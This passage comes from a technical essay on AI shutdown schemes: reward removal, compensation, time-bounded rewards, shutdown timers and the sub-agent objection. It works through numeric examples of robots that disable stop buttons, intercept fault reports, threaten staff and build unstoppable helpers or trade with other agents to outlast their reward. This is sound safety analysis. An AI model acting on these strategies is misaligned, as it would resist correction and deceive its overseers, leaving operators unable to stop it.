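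In the planning world, leaving the button alone is worth 100 to the factory robot and disabling it is worth 95, the same as with compensation. Holtman had earlier used a balancing term, similar to the indifference correction, for an agent whose reward function people can update from a terminal. A version of that agent based on counterfactual planning behaves identically, and Holtman argues that its safety properties are much easier to see.

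The design removes the agent's direct reason to protect itself from the button, but indirect reasons remain. An agent that makes paperclips might consider threatening people until they help. If it predicts their reactions accurately, it may find that the threat works better when it blocks their access to the button first. The agent has no reason to try this if it expects people to reach the button first every time, but if it has a good chance of blocking the button before they get there, doing so may be its best plan.

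The agent might also have a use for the hardware. Holtman describes an agent that takes its input terminal apart for spare parts or scrap metal, and suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and an easier source of materials nearby. In the two-shift factory, a spare cable close to the line could remove the robot's reason to take the button's wiring. But designers would have to anticipate each such use, and the agent could still damage the button through an error in its model or a random exploratory action.

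The false model can also cause problems. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work, which had counter-intuitive effects on the agent's behaviour in the real world. Stopping the agent also doesn't automatically stop any sub-agents it has built. Holtman discussed this problem in 2019 and still describes it as unsolved.

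## Rewards that expire at a set time

With time-bounded reward, the agent can earn reward only until a fixed time, whatever it does and whatever people ask of it. Reward removal and utility indifference instead depend on a stop request, and the agent may be able to influence whether one comes.

The reward therefore expires at a fixed time, even if people want the agent to stop earlier. If they find a fault two minutes into a ten-minute run, the timer gives the agent no reason to stop for them. On the other hand, the agent can't bring the end forward or put it off, because the ten minutes will pass whatever it does.

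### Discounting, outside limits and moving horizons

Discounting never reduces a later reward to nothing unless γ is 0. With γ at 0.99, a reward 600 steps away keeps about 0.24 per cent of its value, so 1,000 units then count for 2.4 now. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh anything nearer. If reward instead ends at step 600, a reward at step 599 counts in full, but one at step 601 counts for nothing, however large.

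Operators can also impose a time limit from outside. A commenter in the forum thread *ejt's shortform* cites real-time control systems, which shut down with an error if the software has no decision ready by a deadline. A hardware timer can do the same by sending a reset signal directly to the processor. The timer works without the agent's cooperation, but it doesn't change the agent's goal. If the agent could have earned more reward after the reset, it has the same reason to disable the timer as the factory robot has to disable its button. A hardware timer is probably more useful as a backup for an agent that gains nothing by outlasting it.

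A third kind of limit stays a fixed number of steps ahead of the agent. Holtman describes a "short time horizon agent" that plans only N steps ahead but keeps acting forever. It never starts a plan that would bring reward only after more than N steps, so its actions are easier for overseers to interpret. Mistakes in its reward function about the far future also have no immediate effect on safety. But it always has something to lose by shutting down. If each step is worth 1 unit and the agent looks 10 steps ahead, a shutdown loses it 10 units at its first step and 10 at its millionth. If reward instead ends at step 600, a shutdown loses the agent 600 units at the start, 10 units at step 590 and nothing at the end.

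A moving horizon can also make an agent reverse its own plans. Suppose it can have 1 unit of reward at step 8 or 5 units at step 12, but not both. At step 0 it looks only as far as step 10, so it commits to the first. At step 2 it can see both, and it would give up some reward to undo the commitment. An agent with an accurate clock and a fixed end time after step 12 counts both rewards from the start. Its later choices agree with its earlier ones, so it has no reason to rewrite itself to prevent a change of mind.

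### The shutdown timer

Like reward removal, ending the reward leaves a tie between being on and being off. The shutdown timer breaks the tie with a penalty. The agent collects reward for its task for τ steps. At the next step it receives 0 if it is off and a large negative reward if it is still running. If the task reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, the size of the penalty is

C × τ × (r_max − r_min),

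where C is a number greater than 1 that the designers choose. The rest of the product is the largest difference that the agent's conduct could make to its task reward, so the penalty is C times everything at stake in the task.

Take a laundry-folding robot that works for 600 steps of one second each and earns between 0 and 1 per step. With C at 100, the penalty is 60,000. If some policy makes shutdown certain, the best policy has the robot off at the deadline with probability at least 0.99. The proof compares the two:

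1. A robot that is certain to be off at the deadline never pays the penalty. Even if it folds nothing, its total is at least 0.
2. A robot that is off with probability p earns at most 600 from folding, and its expected penalty is (1 − p) × 60,000.
3. If p is below 0.99, the expected penalty is more than 600, so the expected total is below 0.
4. The robot in step 1 does better, so no policy with p below 0.99 is optimal.

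The same steps with other numbers give a probability of at least 1 − 1/C. The range from r_min to r_max must include the reward the robot receives for being off before the deadline, or the first step could fail.

This is a worst case. The robot would accept a 1 per cent chance of missing the deadline only if that gained it all 600 units. It loses at most 10 units by stopping ten seconds early, so it will do so if that lowers the chance of missing the deadline by more than one in 6,000.

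The assumption that some policy makes shutdown certain is false for real machines, and a careful reasoner wouldn't assign it probability 1. Suppose even the most reliable shutdown routine fails with probability ε. The cautious robot in step 1 then expects to lose ε × 60,000, and the same comparison gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/C − ε. If ε is 0.001, the guaranteed minimum drops from 0.99 to 0.989.

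The guarantee is almost as strong, but the robot now benefits from anything that makes its shutdown more reliable. How much it will give up for that reliability depends on C.

| C | Penalty | Guaranteed chance of being off, if certain shutdown is possible | Value of removing a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6,000 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 0.99 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 600,000 | 0.999 | 600 |
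| 10,000 | 6,000,000 | 0.9999 | 6,000 |

Some of this concern is welcome. Unlike an indifferent robot, the robot with C at 100 would sacrifice up to 60 units of work to keep its shutdown behaviour reliable. With C at 10,000, removing the same small risk is worth ten times as much as the entire task. The robot might then leave the laundry and spend its ten minutes working on its off switch, or build a second machine to make sure that the robot shuts down. So designers have a reason to keep C modest, and there seems little point in making 1/C much smaller than the hardware's failure rate.

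A robot that learns by trial and error needs the time as one of its inputs. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of an action a from the state s alone. With a timer, the estimate also depends on the step t:

Q(t, s, a) = R(t, s, a) + the expected value of the best action at step t + 1.

The value is zero after the last step, and the calculation works backwards from there. The robot may see the same pile of shirts at second 300 and at the deadline, but it should be folding them at second 300 and be off at the deadline, so it needs a clock to tell the two situations apart.

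### Tampering with the clock

The robot leaves its clock alone because it judges any change by its present reward function. Suppose that at second 500 it considers setting the clock back by 200 seconds. It would then go on folding until second 800, but folding after second 600 earns nothing, and it would incur the penalty of 60,000 for still running at the deadline. Setting the clock forward would make it stop early and lose reward.

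This argument assumes that the reward depends on the actual time. If the program that gives the reward reads the same clock as the robot, the robot can hold that clock at 599 and collect reward indefinitely. This is the same wireheading problem as the chess program that reports false wins. Designers could instead take the time from a source the agent can't reach, such as a consensus of several satellites. A more elaborate version is a space probe, launched years beforehand, that broadcasts the time with a cryptographic signature. The agent couldn't forge a new message without the probe's secret key, although it might be able to replay an old one.

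### Doubt about the time

An agent that doesn't tamper with its clock can still doubt that the set time has come. Omohundro (2009), in the talk *AI and the Future of Human Morality*, describes a chess machine that is allowed to run only on particular hardware. It studies for a year, plays the world champion and turns itself off. Carl Shulman pointed out a flaw in this design, which Omohundro had thought harmless. Before turning itself off, the machine can't be sure that the year is over, that its opponent was really the champion, or that it isn't in a simulation. If turning off by mistake would be bad enough, even a small doubt makes it worth investigating first, and Omohundro thinks the machine might use up all the resources in the universe doing so. Peter (2008), in *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks*, reports that this objection contributed to Omohundro's decision to largely stop building intelligent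 software.

The more the agent could lose, the more serious the doubt is. Suppose the laundry robot has time-bounded reward but no penalty. Its clock reads 600, and it sees a one-in-a-million chance that its ten minutes have only just begun. Carrying on is worth at most 600 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0006 units. That is still more than zero, so the robot will stay on if it loses nothing by doing so. Its behaviour could also become very odd, because it would plan only for the unlikely worlds in which it still has time. But a reward of 0.001 units for shutting down would be enough to make it shut down. Omohundro's example requires a loss so large that it matters even when multiplied by a tiny probability, and a bounded reward rules that out.

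With the penalty, doubt about the time makes the robot stop sooner. Suppose its clock may be wrong by up to ten seconds in either direction, with every error equally likely. Once the clock shows 590, each further second carries at least a one-in-twenty chance of passing the deadline, which means an expected loss of 3,000 units. The robot could gain at most 20 units by working on, so it shuts down at about 590. It still has a reason to worry about whether the shutdown will work, and it can't check once it is off. It will therefore check beforehand for as long as the improvement in reliability is worth more than the folding it misses.

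Omohundro considered giving the chess machine no utility if the world isn't as its designers think. That creates a different problem, because the machine can earn utility only if they are right. It would therefore act as though they were certainly right, and it would give up nothing to check. A laundry robot with this rule wouldn't stop folding for even one second to check a clock it had good reason to distrust.

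Tyler finds the whole objection unconvincing and considers a machine that switches itself off at a set time fairly tractable to build. In Tyler's view, doubts without good evidence don't keep a well-built agent running. Designers could also keep the value of being off equal to the expected value of staying on. That would counter the doubt, but it is a form of utility indifference and has the same drawbacks. For a task with bounded reward, a small fixed reward for being off seems simpler.

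### Letting the agent choose when to stop

Designers have to guess a fixed limit in advance. If they set it too short, the agent leaves the job unfinished. If they set it too long, the agent finishes early and spends the remaining hours pursuing tiny improvements. In one variant, the agent picks its own stopping time T and maximises

U(T) − λT.

U(T) scores the state of the world at time T and stays between U_min and U_max. The designers choose λ > 0, which sets how much the agent loses for each unit of time it uses.

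This puts a ceiling on how long the agent will run. If it stops at once, T is zero and it gets at least U_min. If it runs until T, it gets at most U_max − λT. Running that long can be the best choice only if U_max − λT is at least U_min, which means that

T ≤ (U_max − U_min) / λ.

The agent will normally stop well before this. Suppose a cleaning robot scores 0 for a dirty floor and 100 for a spotless one, and removes about 1 per cent of the remaining dirt each second. It gains about 1 point in the first second and less in each later second. It stops when another second of work would gain it less than λ.

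| λ | Robot stops after | Score for the floor | Longest possible run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 461 seconds | 99 | 10,000 seconds |
| 0.1 | 230 seconds | 90 | 1,000 seconds |
| 0.5 | 69 seconds | 50 | 200 seconds |
| 1 | 0 seconds | 0 | 100 seconds |

Designers need to know roughly what a second is worth, but not how long cleaning takes. If they set λ at 1 or more, the robot is safe but does nothing.

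The time penalty also rewards haste. Suppose the agent needs a part that normally takes weeks to arrive. It could save most of that time if it can threaten the factory's staff into working day and night, and the formula penalizes the threat only if U does. Haste can also help, since deceiving people takes time and an agent in a hurry may find it quicker to do the job honestly.

Designers would probably want T to measure physical time rather than the agent's own computing steps. Otherwise the agent could avoid the penalty by handing the computation to another machine.

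The formula doesn't cover what the agent does after T. If the agent is still running and has any doubt about whether T has passed, it will keep working as if T hasn't passed. A further term can reward the agent in proportion to the probability that it is off at T. This term requires a definition of "off" and, if its value lies between 0 and 1, raises the ceiling slightly, to (U_max − U_min + 1)/λ.

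### Stopping the agent early

The two-shift factory robot's reward already has a time limit, because it earns nothing after the second shift. The robot still disables its shutdown button. A time limit caps what an agent can lose by stopping early, but the agent still has something to lose until the limit arrives.

The cap can greatly change how likely a stop must be before the robot resists. Suppose the laundry robot can spend two minutes making itself impossible to stop, losing 120 units of reward from folding. If it doesn't, people may stop it just after those two minutes. With ten minutes left, the robot resists if it thinks the chance of being stopped is above 25 per cent. With five minutes left, the chance has to be above 67 per cent, and with four minutes or less the robot never gains by resisting. If its reward ran for a million seconds, or about twelve days, a chance of just over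 0.012 per cent would be enough at the start. An agent with no end time and little discounting may resist at far smaller chances.

Designers could therefore use many short runs in place of one long one. If the factory robot's reward ended after the first shift, the robot would have nothing to lose from being shut down between shifts. People could inspect it during the break, and it would stay off unless somebody chose to restart it. Designers could shorten the runs as agents became more dangerous. However, the robot would still have a reason to resist being stopped in the middle of a shift, and short runs are only useful for work that people can divide up.

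### Harm within the limit

A time limit discourages plans that take longer than the limit. If seizing control of the world takes at least a day, a robot whose reward expires after ten minutes gains nothing by starting. But the designers would have to know how fast the agent can act. A very capable agent might do great damage within hours, and for some even a few seconds could be too long.

Shortening the time limit can also increase the harm an agent does before it reduces it. An agent that shares people's aims serves them best if it values the distant future as they do. If its reward ends after a year, it may wear out machinery or use up supplies that people will need later. With a much shorter limit, it has too little time to do much damage. The point at which shortening the limit starts to reduce harm depends on the agent's abilities, and a safe limit may be too short for the job. An agent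 with enough time and ability to complete a task that changes the whole world would probably also have enough to take control of the world.

*MONA* (2025), which studies training with a shortened horizon, treats the choice of horizon as a trade-off between safety and performance. Planning over the full task always achieves the most reward, but among shorter horizons, a longer one can do worse than a shorter one. An agent that looks M steps ahead can also end up exploiting its reward in a way that takes more than M steps, if the preparation happens to increase its reward by itself. For instance, a robot might collect every key in a building because the keys help it fetch laundry faster, and later discover that it can lock people out. *MONA* therefore offers no guarantee against such exploits, even with perfect optimisation, but it argues that a real-world agent is very unlikely to find and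 carry them out without planning them.

### Damage after the limit

An agent can cause some kinds of delayed damage without planning it. In Tyler's example, an agent values nothing after the year 2100, so it has no reason to protect the world of 2101 from its waste. If storing the waste safely takes effort, and a cheap container will last until 2100, the agent uses the cheap container. Similarly, a construction robot whose reward ends at the final inspection could put up a tower that collapses a week later, if the inspectors can't see the weakness. Tyler compares this to a theory of ageing in which natural selection pushes the effects of harmful genes into late life, when they reduce reproduction less.

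Such an agent doesn't value damage that comes after the time limit, but it will cause that damage for any gain before the limit. Other agents with longer-term aims might supply that gain in return for something they can use later. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that outsiders could win over many reward-seeking systems by offering them little.

One remedy is to make the agent care about what happens after the time limit, but Tyler points out that this gives it a reason to manage the world after its shutdown, for instance by leaving subcontractors at work. Another is to score the agent, before its time is up, on people's predictions of how its work will turn out. This keeps the reward within the time limit, but people would have to notice the cheap container or the weak tower.

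Tyler adds that the agent can delay damage until after the date only if it has some idea when the date is. If people decide on the spot when to switch it off, it can't rely on the waste staying put until then. But then people again choose when its reward ends, and the agent has a reason to influence that choice.

### A new copy every day

Suppose an agent trades shares for one day and then shuts down. Its reward is the money in a bank account at the end of that day. Its owners will still want money the next day, so they start a new copy every morning. The question is whether this series of short-lived agents could behave like a single agent with long-term plans.

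An argument for the idea is that each copy would earn more if the previous copy had prepared a profitable trade. Suppose a trader earns 100 units on an ordinary day and can spend 10 units preparing a trade that will bring tomorrow's copy an extra 30.

| Today's trader | If yesterday's trader prepared a trade | If it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepares a trade for tomorrow | 120 | 90 |
| Prepares nothing | 130 | 100 |

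If every copy prepares a trade, each one after the first earns 120 a day, compared with 100 if none does. Over a hundred days, the series that cooperates has the higher average return per day, which is the measure its owners use. Owners who compared the two series over that period would keep the agent that plans ahead, even though they rewarded it only for one day's results.

The reply is that no single copy has a reason to take part. Today's copy collects the 30 units from yesterday's trade whether or not it prepares one for tomorrow, and it loses 10 by preparing one, so it earns more in both columns of the table by preparing nothing. Tomorrow's copy can't repay it, because the reward for today's copy will have ended by then, and yesterday's copy can't withdraw the trade as a punishment.

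The two sides are largely answering different questions. The reply describes what a trader would choose if it cared only about its own day, while the case for cooperation describes which trader the owners would end up with. A trader could prepare trades by habit without having reasoned its way to doing so. Whether it does seems to depend on how people train it. A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post about agents that ignore the future, distinguishes between reinforcing individual actions according to the reward that follows them and selecting among whole agents by their long-run results. The first method favours the trader that prepares nothing, and the second makes some cooperation between copies more likely.

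A reward-maximising copy could also cooperate deliberately. In the post's example, an agent can press a button that gives it 1 unit now and takes 10 units from the agent in the next episode. If every agent presses it, each one after the first gets −9, and if none do, each gets 0. An agent that counts only what its own action causes will press, since pressing can't affect what its predecessor did. But the copies run the same program, so an agent might reason that its predecessor almost certainly made the same choice it is about to make. It would then refrain from pressing, even though it doesn't care about the next episode.

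Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. In another version, pressing the button takes 10 units from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses it, but an agent that can't tell which step it is at refrains if it thinks the chance of being past step 1,000 is above one in ten, because its expected loss then exceeds the 1 unit it gains by pressing. A trader that wakes up without knowing which day it is could decide to prepare a trade for a similar reason.

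The owners could use a different agent each day, so that no trader could assume the others would choose as it does. But they would lose the 20 extra units a day that the cooperating copies earn, which gives them a reason to go back to copies. They could also close all positions every evening, so that one day's trader had nothing to leave to the next, but they would lose the same gains.

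## The sub-agent objection, step by step

Reward removal, utility indifference and time-bounded reward each change what one agent can earn. The sub-agent objection is that this agent may set other agents to work, and that the change doesn't apply to them, so the work could continue after people shut down the first agent.

### Early versions

Omohundro's 2008 talk contains an early version of the idea, applied to a different restriction. Designers who don't want a chess robot to improve itself might deny it access to its own source code. The robot could then build an assistant that runs better algorithms and consult it whenever it needed help. This would defeat the purpose of the restriction without the robot ever editing its own program. Omohundro regards any such barrier as just another problem for a goal-driven system to solve.

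Tyler applies the same thought to shutdown, imagining people who tell a machine to turn itself off and then face an "army of its minions and hired help" still working on the original task. The machine might have built this army because more agents can do more work, and because a machine that expects an attack on its centre of operations is safer with its sensors and actuators spread among subcontractors.

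The essay is undated. It cites the transcript of the talk, which Omohundro posted on 18 February 2009, so Tyler probably wrote it in 2009 or later.

The force of the objection depends on whether the machine cares what happens after its switch-off date, which Tyler treats as a dilemma. If it cares, it gains by leaving agents behind, since it will be off by then and can act only through them. If it doesn't care, it gains nothing by leaving agents behind, but it also has no reason to switch off any that it happens to have.

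Soares and colleagues turned the concern into the fourth of their five conditions. Armstrong wrote about it in a 2015 forum post titled *The subagent problem is really hard*.

### The premises and the two conclusions

The argument needs a term for whatever makes a sub-agent obey the stop request or the time limit that binds its maker. Call this a stop mechanism. The premises are then:

1. The changed reward applies to one particular agent.
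2. That agent can build, copy or hire other agents, or set them running.
3. Giving those agents a stop mechanism costs the first agent something and earns it nothing.

It follows that the agent has no reason to include a stop mechanism in what it builds. The three premises don't establish the stronger conclusion people often draw, that the agent has a positive reason to build sub-agents that nobody can stop. That conclusion also requires the premise that the agent gains something from work that continues after the stop, or from a helper that people can't interfere with.

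An agent with only the weak reason leaves out the stop mechanism to save time, so a small reward or a routine inspection might change its choice. An agent with the strong reason will give up resources to make its sub-agents unstoppable, and it may try to evade the inspection.

### Does the change bind only one agent?

All three schemes are rules about the reward or utility of a named agent, so the premise holds for them as they stand. But shutting down that agent can also stop helpers the rules don't cover. If a helper draws its power from the factory robot, or waits for the robot's instructions before each job, it will stop when the robot does. The objection applies only to helpers that can keep working without the agent.

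An agent that rewrites itself is a partial exception. If the new version runs on the same machine, a test of whether that machine is off also covers the new version, but the test doesn't cover a copy on another server. With a corrective reward, even the version on the same machine could be a problem, because the agent loses nothing by deleting the correction when it rewrites itself.

Designers might try to make the rule cover everything the agent builds, but they would first have to define a sub-agent, which is difficult.

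### Can the agent build others?

MuZero can't create a sub-agent, and neither can most software, but the ability required is modest. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software that will control the heavy machinery. That software can be less capable than the agent, as long as it keeps acting after the agent is shut down.

For the same reason, the agent need not be planning to escape its button. It would write the software whether or not the button existed, and it decides on the stop mechanism along with many other design details.

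### Does a stop mechanism cost something and earn nothing?

This is the premise most likely to fail. A stop mechanism usually takes time to design and test, but some parts come with one. Suppose the robot builds its helper from standard control units that already obey the factory's button. Removing that feature would take extra work, so an agent that gains nothing from an unstoppable helper would leave it in place. Where only the weak conclusion holds, what the agent builds therefore depends largely on what is easiest, which people can often arrange in advance.

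The mechanism may also be useful to the agent. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the helper jams the line during the first shift, and that a jam loses the robot 30 units unless it can stop the helper in time. A stop mechanism saves 1.5 units on average, so the robot will include one even if doing so loses it 1 unit. But the robot only needs a switch that it can operate itself. If nobody else can operate the switch, nobody can use it to stop the helper after a stop request has turned the robot off.

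People's reactions can give the robot a better reason to include the mechanism. Soares and colleagues mention in passing that an agent might take extra care to make a sub-agent corrigible because this helps to convince the programmers that the agent is corrigible too. Suppose the factory's operators inspect the helper, and finding it unstoppable would alarm them enough to raise the chance of a stop request from 0.4 to 0.5. Under reward removal, the robot expects 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 75 if it leaves the mechanism out. If including the mechanism lowers its total by 1 unit, it expects 50 + 0.6 × 50 − 1 = 79. The inspection therefore gives the robot a reason to include the mechanism, at least if the inspectors can recognise a dummy. A dummy that satisfied them and lowered the total by only half a unit would bring the robot 79.5.

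Inspection works here only because the robot would still lose reward if it received a stop request. Exact compensation removes that loss, so the operators can no longer use it to influence the robot. Time-bounded reward has the same effect if the reward has already run out by the time anyone presses the button. So a scheme that makes the robot more willing to accept its own shutdown can also make it less careful about what it builds.

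### A helper in the two-shift factory

Suppose the robot builds a helper during the first shift to bring parts to the line. The 50 units for each shift already include whatever the helper adds. As before, people request a stop between the shifts with probability 0.4. Fitting the helper with a stop mechanism reduces the robot's reward by 1 unit. Without the mechanism, the helper keeps working after people stop the robot, and it can run the line alone.

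| What the robot maximises | Helper with stop mechanism | Helper without | Gain from leaving it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward, with none after a request | 79 | 80 | 1 |
| Factory output, when a request stops only the robot | 79 | 100 | 21 |
| Reward, with compensation for a stop | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| Reward for the first shift only | 49 | 50 | 1 |

Under reward removal, the robot still expects 80 without the mechanism. The helper's work after a shutdown request adds nothing to this, because the robot no longer earns reward by then. The robot leaves the mechanism out only to save 1 unit. It could also start more helpers in the minute or so between the request and powering down, but it would gain nothing from them.

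Until a shutdown request arrives, the robot still has a motive to avoid one, and a helper can make one less likely. Suppose the helper also intercepts fault reports before they reach the operators, which cuts the chance of a request from 0.4 to 0.1. The robot's expected reward is then 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 95.

That gives the robot a strong reason to build this helper, but only a weak reason to make it unstoppable. The helper does its work before any request arrives, so a stop mechanism that responds only to the robot's own button would still lower the robot's expected total by just 1 unit, to 94. The mechanism becomes a larger handicap if people can use it separately. Suppose they discover the helper half the time and stop it before it has intercepted anything. The chance of a request then averages 0.25, and the robot expects 50 + 0.75 × 50 − 1 = 86.5. An unstoppable helper is now worth 8.5 units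 more than a stoppable one.

The robot already had a reason to hide faults and could do so without help. A sub-agent gives it another way to do so, which is most useful where designers have blocked the others. In the earlier example, a penalty of 30 units for interfering with its operators reduced the value of disabling the button from 95 to 65. If the penalty covers only the robot's own actions, having a helper interfere on its behalf is still worth 95. The assistant robot example has the same structure, with a ban on editing code instead of a penalty.

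The weak conclusion holds against reward removal wherever a stop mechanism's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The strong conclusion holds only for helpers that protect the robot from a request, and such helpers result from the motive that reward removal leaves unchanged.

### Goals that count the outcome

The objection is strongest for the robot that maximises factory output. The robot has a 0.4 probability of being off during the second shift, but a helper that can't be stopped makes the 50 units anyway, so the expected output is 100. If the helper has a stop mechanism, the line is idle after a request, and the expected output is 80 − 1 = 79. Of the 21-unit difference, 20 units come from work that people have asked to end.

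If the robot had no helper, it would give up almost 20 units to build an unstoppable one. With that replacement in place, it would not need to disable its button or mislead anyone about its own condition. Even after the shutdown request, it has a reason to spend its last minute starting another helper.

Penalizing an agent for its own running time makes this problem worse. The cleaning robot, for example, chooses when to stop and loses λ points for each second it runs. With λ at 0.5, it works for about 69 seconds and leaves the floor with a score of 50, for a total of about 15. But if the score depends on how clean the floor eventually becomes, and the robot can start a helper in five seconds, it does so and turns itself off. The helper then makes the floor spotless, and the robot's total is 100 − 2.5 = 97.5. A more capable helper gives the robot reason to shut down sooner.

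Rewarding the robot for past achievements removes this motive. The robot gets credit only for what has happened by the time it stops, and its designers can define the reward to end there. If it hands over and leaves after five seconds, the floor is still dirty and it gets −2.5, whereas staying to clean for 69 seconds earns it about 15. The robot no longer gains from controlling the future, either directly or through something it has built.

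A reward for past achievements doesn't discourage helpers that work quickly. If a helper could make the floor spotless by the twentieth second, the robot would collect 100 − 10 = 90 and turn itself off, and the helper might keep scrubbing all night. The robot has no reason to want or prevent this. Changing from a world-state objective to a reward objective therefore reduces the strong conclusion to the weak one.

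The reduction depends on the reward actually being for past achievements. If designers score the agent on people's predictions of how its work will turn out, the agent receives the score before the time limit, so it looks like a reward for past achievements. But people may predict a better outcome if they see a capable helper in place to look after the work. The agent would then have a reason to leave a helper behind, and perhaps to make that helper hard to stop.

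### Compensation and the price of a switch

With compensation, the robot expects a score of 100 without the stop mechanism and 99 with it. The theorem by Soares and colleagues that explains why the robot doesn't replace its worn brake also applies to the helper. If designers gave the robot a score of −1,000 for leaving a helper running, the compensation after a stop would increase to cancel the loss.

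Soares and colleagues conclude that making the agent act as if nobody will press the button directly conflicts with the condition on sub-agents. They expect this to be harder to fix than the agent's tendency to manage the news, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is central to the method. They add that Armstrong's original version avoids this failure but not the problem of bad gambles.

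Compensation does remove most of the strong conclusion. Without it, the robot that maximises factory output gains 21 units by leaving the mechanism out. If designers compensate the robot for the lost second shift, it gains nothing from having a helper work that shift, and its gain from leaving the mechanism out falls to 1 unit.

One exception is the small arm that pressed the button whenever the customer cancelled an order. It could itself be a sub-agent, and the robot would have a strong reason to build it, but it would bring about stop requests rather than evade them. So the weak conclusion is the one that matters against the theorem's kind of compensation. It is unusually secure because the operators can't get the robot to fit a stop mechanism by threatening to shut it down, as they could under reward removal.

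### Selling help after the deadline

When reward ends with the first shift, the robot gets 50 without the mechanism and 49 with it. It isn't obvious why such a robot would deliberately build a longer-lived helper. The timer penalizes the robot for staying on, but there is no penalty for leaving a helper on.

According to the trade objection, the robot can have a positive reason to build a helper that outlasts its own reward. The robot may not care about the second shift, but other parties do, and some may be willing to help now in return for help later. The laundry robot, for instance, could create another AI that lasts for years and accumulates resources, promise those resources to some long-lived agent, and get that agent's help with the shirts straight away. In the factory, suppose a longer-lived party gives the robot 10 units during the first shift in return for help during the second.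 The robot then expects 60 units if it builds the helper.

Whether the robot also has a reason to make the helper unstoppable depends on whether the buyer expects people to interrupt the work. If the probability of an interruption is 0.4, a helper that obeys people is less reliable, and the buyer might pay only 6 units for it. The robot would then get 50 − 1 + 6 = 55 with the stop mechanism and 60 without it. If the buyer expects no interruption, the robot gets 59 with the mechanism and 60 without it, so only the weak reason remains.

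The buyer also has little reason to trust the robot's promise alone, because the robot loses nothing by having cheated once its reward has ended. A careful buyer would want to check in advance how the sub-agent will behave. Omohundro suggests that AIs might be able to prove their future conduct by showing each other their source code. If they didn't want to reveal everything, they could build a proxy whose code both sides can examine, like an escrow agent. A sub-agent that outlives its maker could serve as that proxy. A buyer that can't look far ahead or can't read the code would offer less, which limits how much influence over the future the robot can sell.

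The buyer in this trade doesn't need to be long-lived. Suppose agent A can earn reward on days 1 and 2, agent B on days 2 and 3, and agent C on days 3 and 4. C needs something on day 4, and preparation for it has to start on day 2. On day 2, B gives A 10 units to start a helper on the job, and on day 3, C gives B 12 units for the result. Each agent gains within its own two days, but together they carry out a project that none of them would have planned alone. The system as a whole could therefore pursue long-term plans even if its designers gave every agent a short time limit.

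A defender of the time limit can grant all this and answer that the limit didn't create the motive, because the buyer would make the same offer to an agent whose reward never ran out. Imitation works similarly. If the robot earns reward for acting as a human manager would, and human managers hire staff for next month, the robot will arrange next month's work too. In both cases the long-term aim comes from somebody else. The time limit avoids the systematic reason to seek long-term control that nearly any task gives an agent with no end date.

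That seems right, but the limit also removes a reason to refuse. Suppose the helper's later work damages the line and reduces the second shift's reward by 20 units. A robot that earned reward in both shifts, with no risk of being stopped, would turn down an offer of 10 units to build the helper, because it would end up with 90 instead of 100. A robot whose reward ends after the first shift accepts, because the damage comes after that. A smaller offer is therefore enough to get the robot to build a lasting helper, though the limit gives it no new reason to build one.

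How much the strong conclusion threatens time-bounded reward therefore depends on who the agent can interact with. Only the weak conclusion applies to an agent in a laundry room with no outside contact, but an agent on the open internet may well find someone willing to pay, in which case the strong conclusion could apply too.

### Insurance against still being on

The shutdown timer can also create a reason for sub-agents without any buyer, because its penalty makes a reliable shutdown valuable to the agent.

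The laundry robot's penalty is 60,000, so removing a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure is worth 60 units to it. If the robot can spend 30 seconds building a guard that cuts its power whenever its shutdown routine fails, it will do so, because it loses only 30 units of folding. The guard has to be active when the robot is supposed to be off, so the clause meant to end the robot's activity gives it a reason to leave another agent running.

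The doubts Shulman raised about the chess machine also apply to the guard. According to Peter, the flaw Shulman found involved a small chance that physics differs from how it appears. A robot that has turned itself off can't investigate such a possibility, but its guard can keep investigating for as long as it runs. The robot gains only from checks that matter at the deadline, because the timer imposes the penalty at a single step. It might value later checks slightly if it distrusts its clock, but it has no reason to make sure the guard ever stops.

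One reply is that the robot must give up a lot of folding to have a guard. With the multiplier C at 10 instead of 100, removing the same risk is worth only 6 units, so the robot won't give up 30 units of folding to do it. This is another reason to keep C modest. A robot that learned by trial and error might also never have seen its shutdown fail, and then it would see no use for a guard.

But building a guard only means giving up the reward the robot could have earned in that time, and that can fall to zero. Suppose the robot has folded the whole pile by second 400. It has 200 seconds left and no more reward to earn from folding, so building a guard worth 6 units is now a good use of its time. An agent that maximises expected reward keeps trying to increase it even when the job is nearly certain to be done.

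The robot may have an easier option than a guard, though: if it tries to shut down at second 400 and fails, it can try again. If the attempts fail independently, two of them reduce the risk to one in a million, and with C at 100 a guard is worth only 0.06 units. Repeated attempts won't help against a fault that defeats all of them, such as a stuck relay, and 0.06 units is still a gain. So the objection still applies, but mostly to agents with very large penalties, unreliable hardware or spare time. A rule that the agent should ignore gains below some threshold would deal with many of the remaining cases.

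An agent that tries to make sure it stays off may not need a sub-agent. Tyler points out that if "off" means taking no positive action after a certain date, the machine has a reason to destroy itself, because then it will surely stay off. The side effects depend on the method, and Tyler's example is a nuclear bomb. The laundry robot could do less damage by burning out its own power supply at second 600. Its reward has ended by then, so it would lose nothing, but its owners would have to buy a new robot.

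## What counts as a sub-agent, and whether building one can be forbidden

An obvious answer to the sub-agent objection is to forbid the agent from building sub-agents, or to take away reward when it does. In the two-shift factory, a helper that intercepted fault reports raised the robot's expected total from 80 to 95. If the robot loses 20 units for building any helper, its expected total with the helper drops to 75, which is less than the 80 it expects without one.

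Either rule needs a test that a program can apply. The definition "another goal-directed system that the agent builds, copies, hires or sets running" is clear enough for a conversation between people, but it leaves many cases undecided.

### Some hard cases

Suppose the factory robot cares about output and wants the line to keep running after people stop it. It could copy its program to another server, or rewrite itself so that the new version ignores the stop request. It could schedule a script that restarts the line at midnight. It could set up a company, hire a night worker, persuade the manager that the line must never stop, or sign a contract that commits a maintenance firm to keeping the line going.

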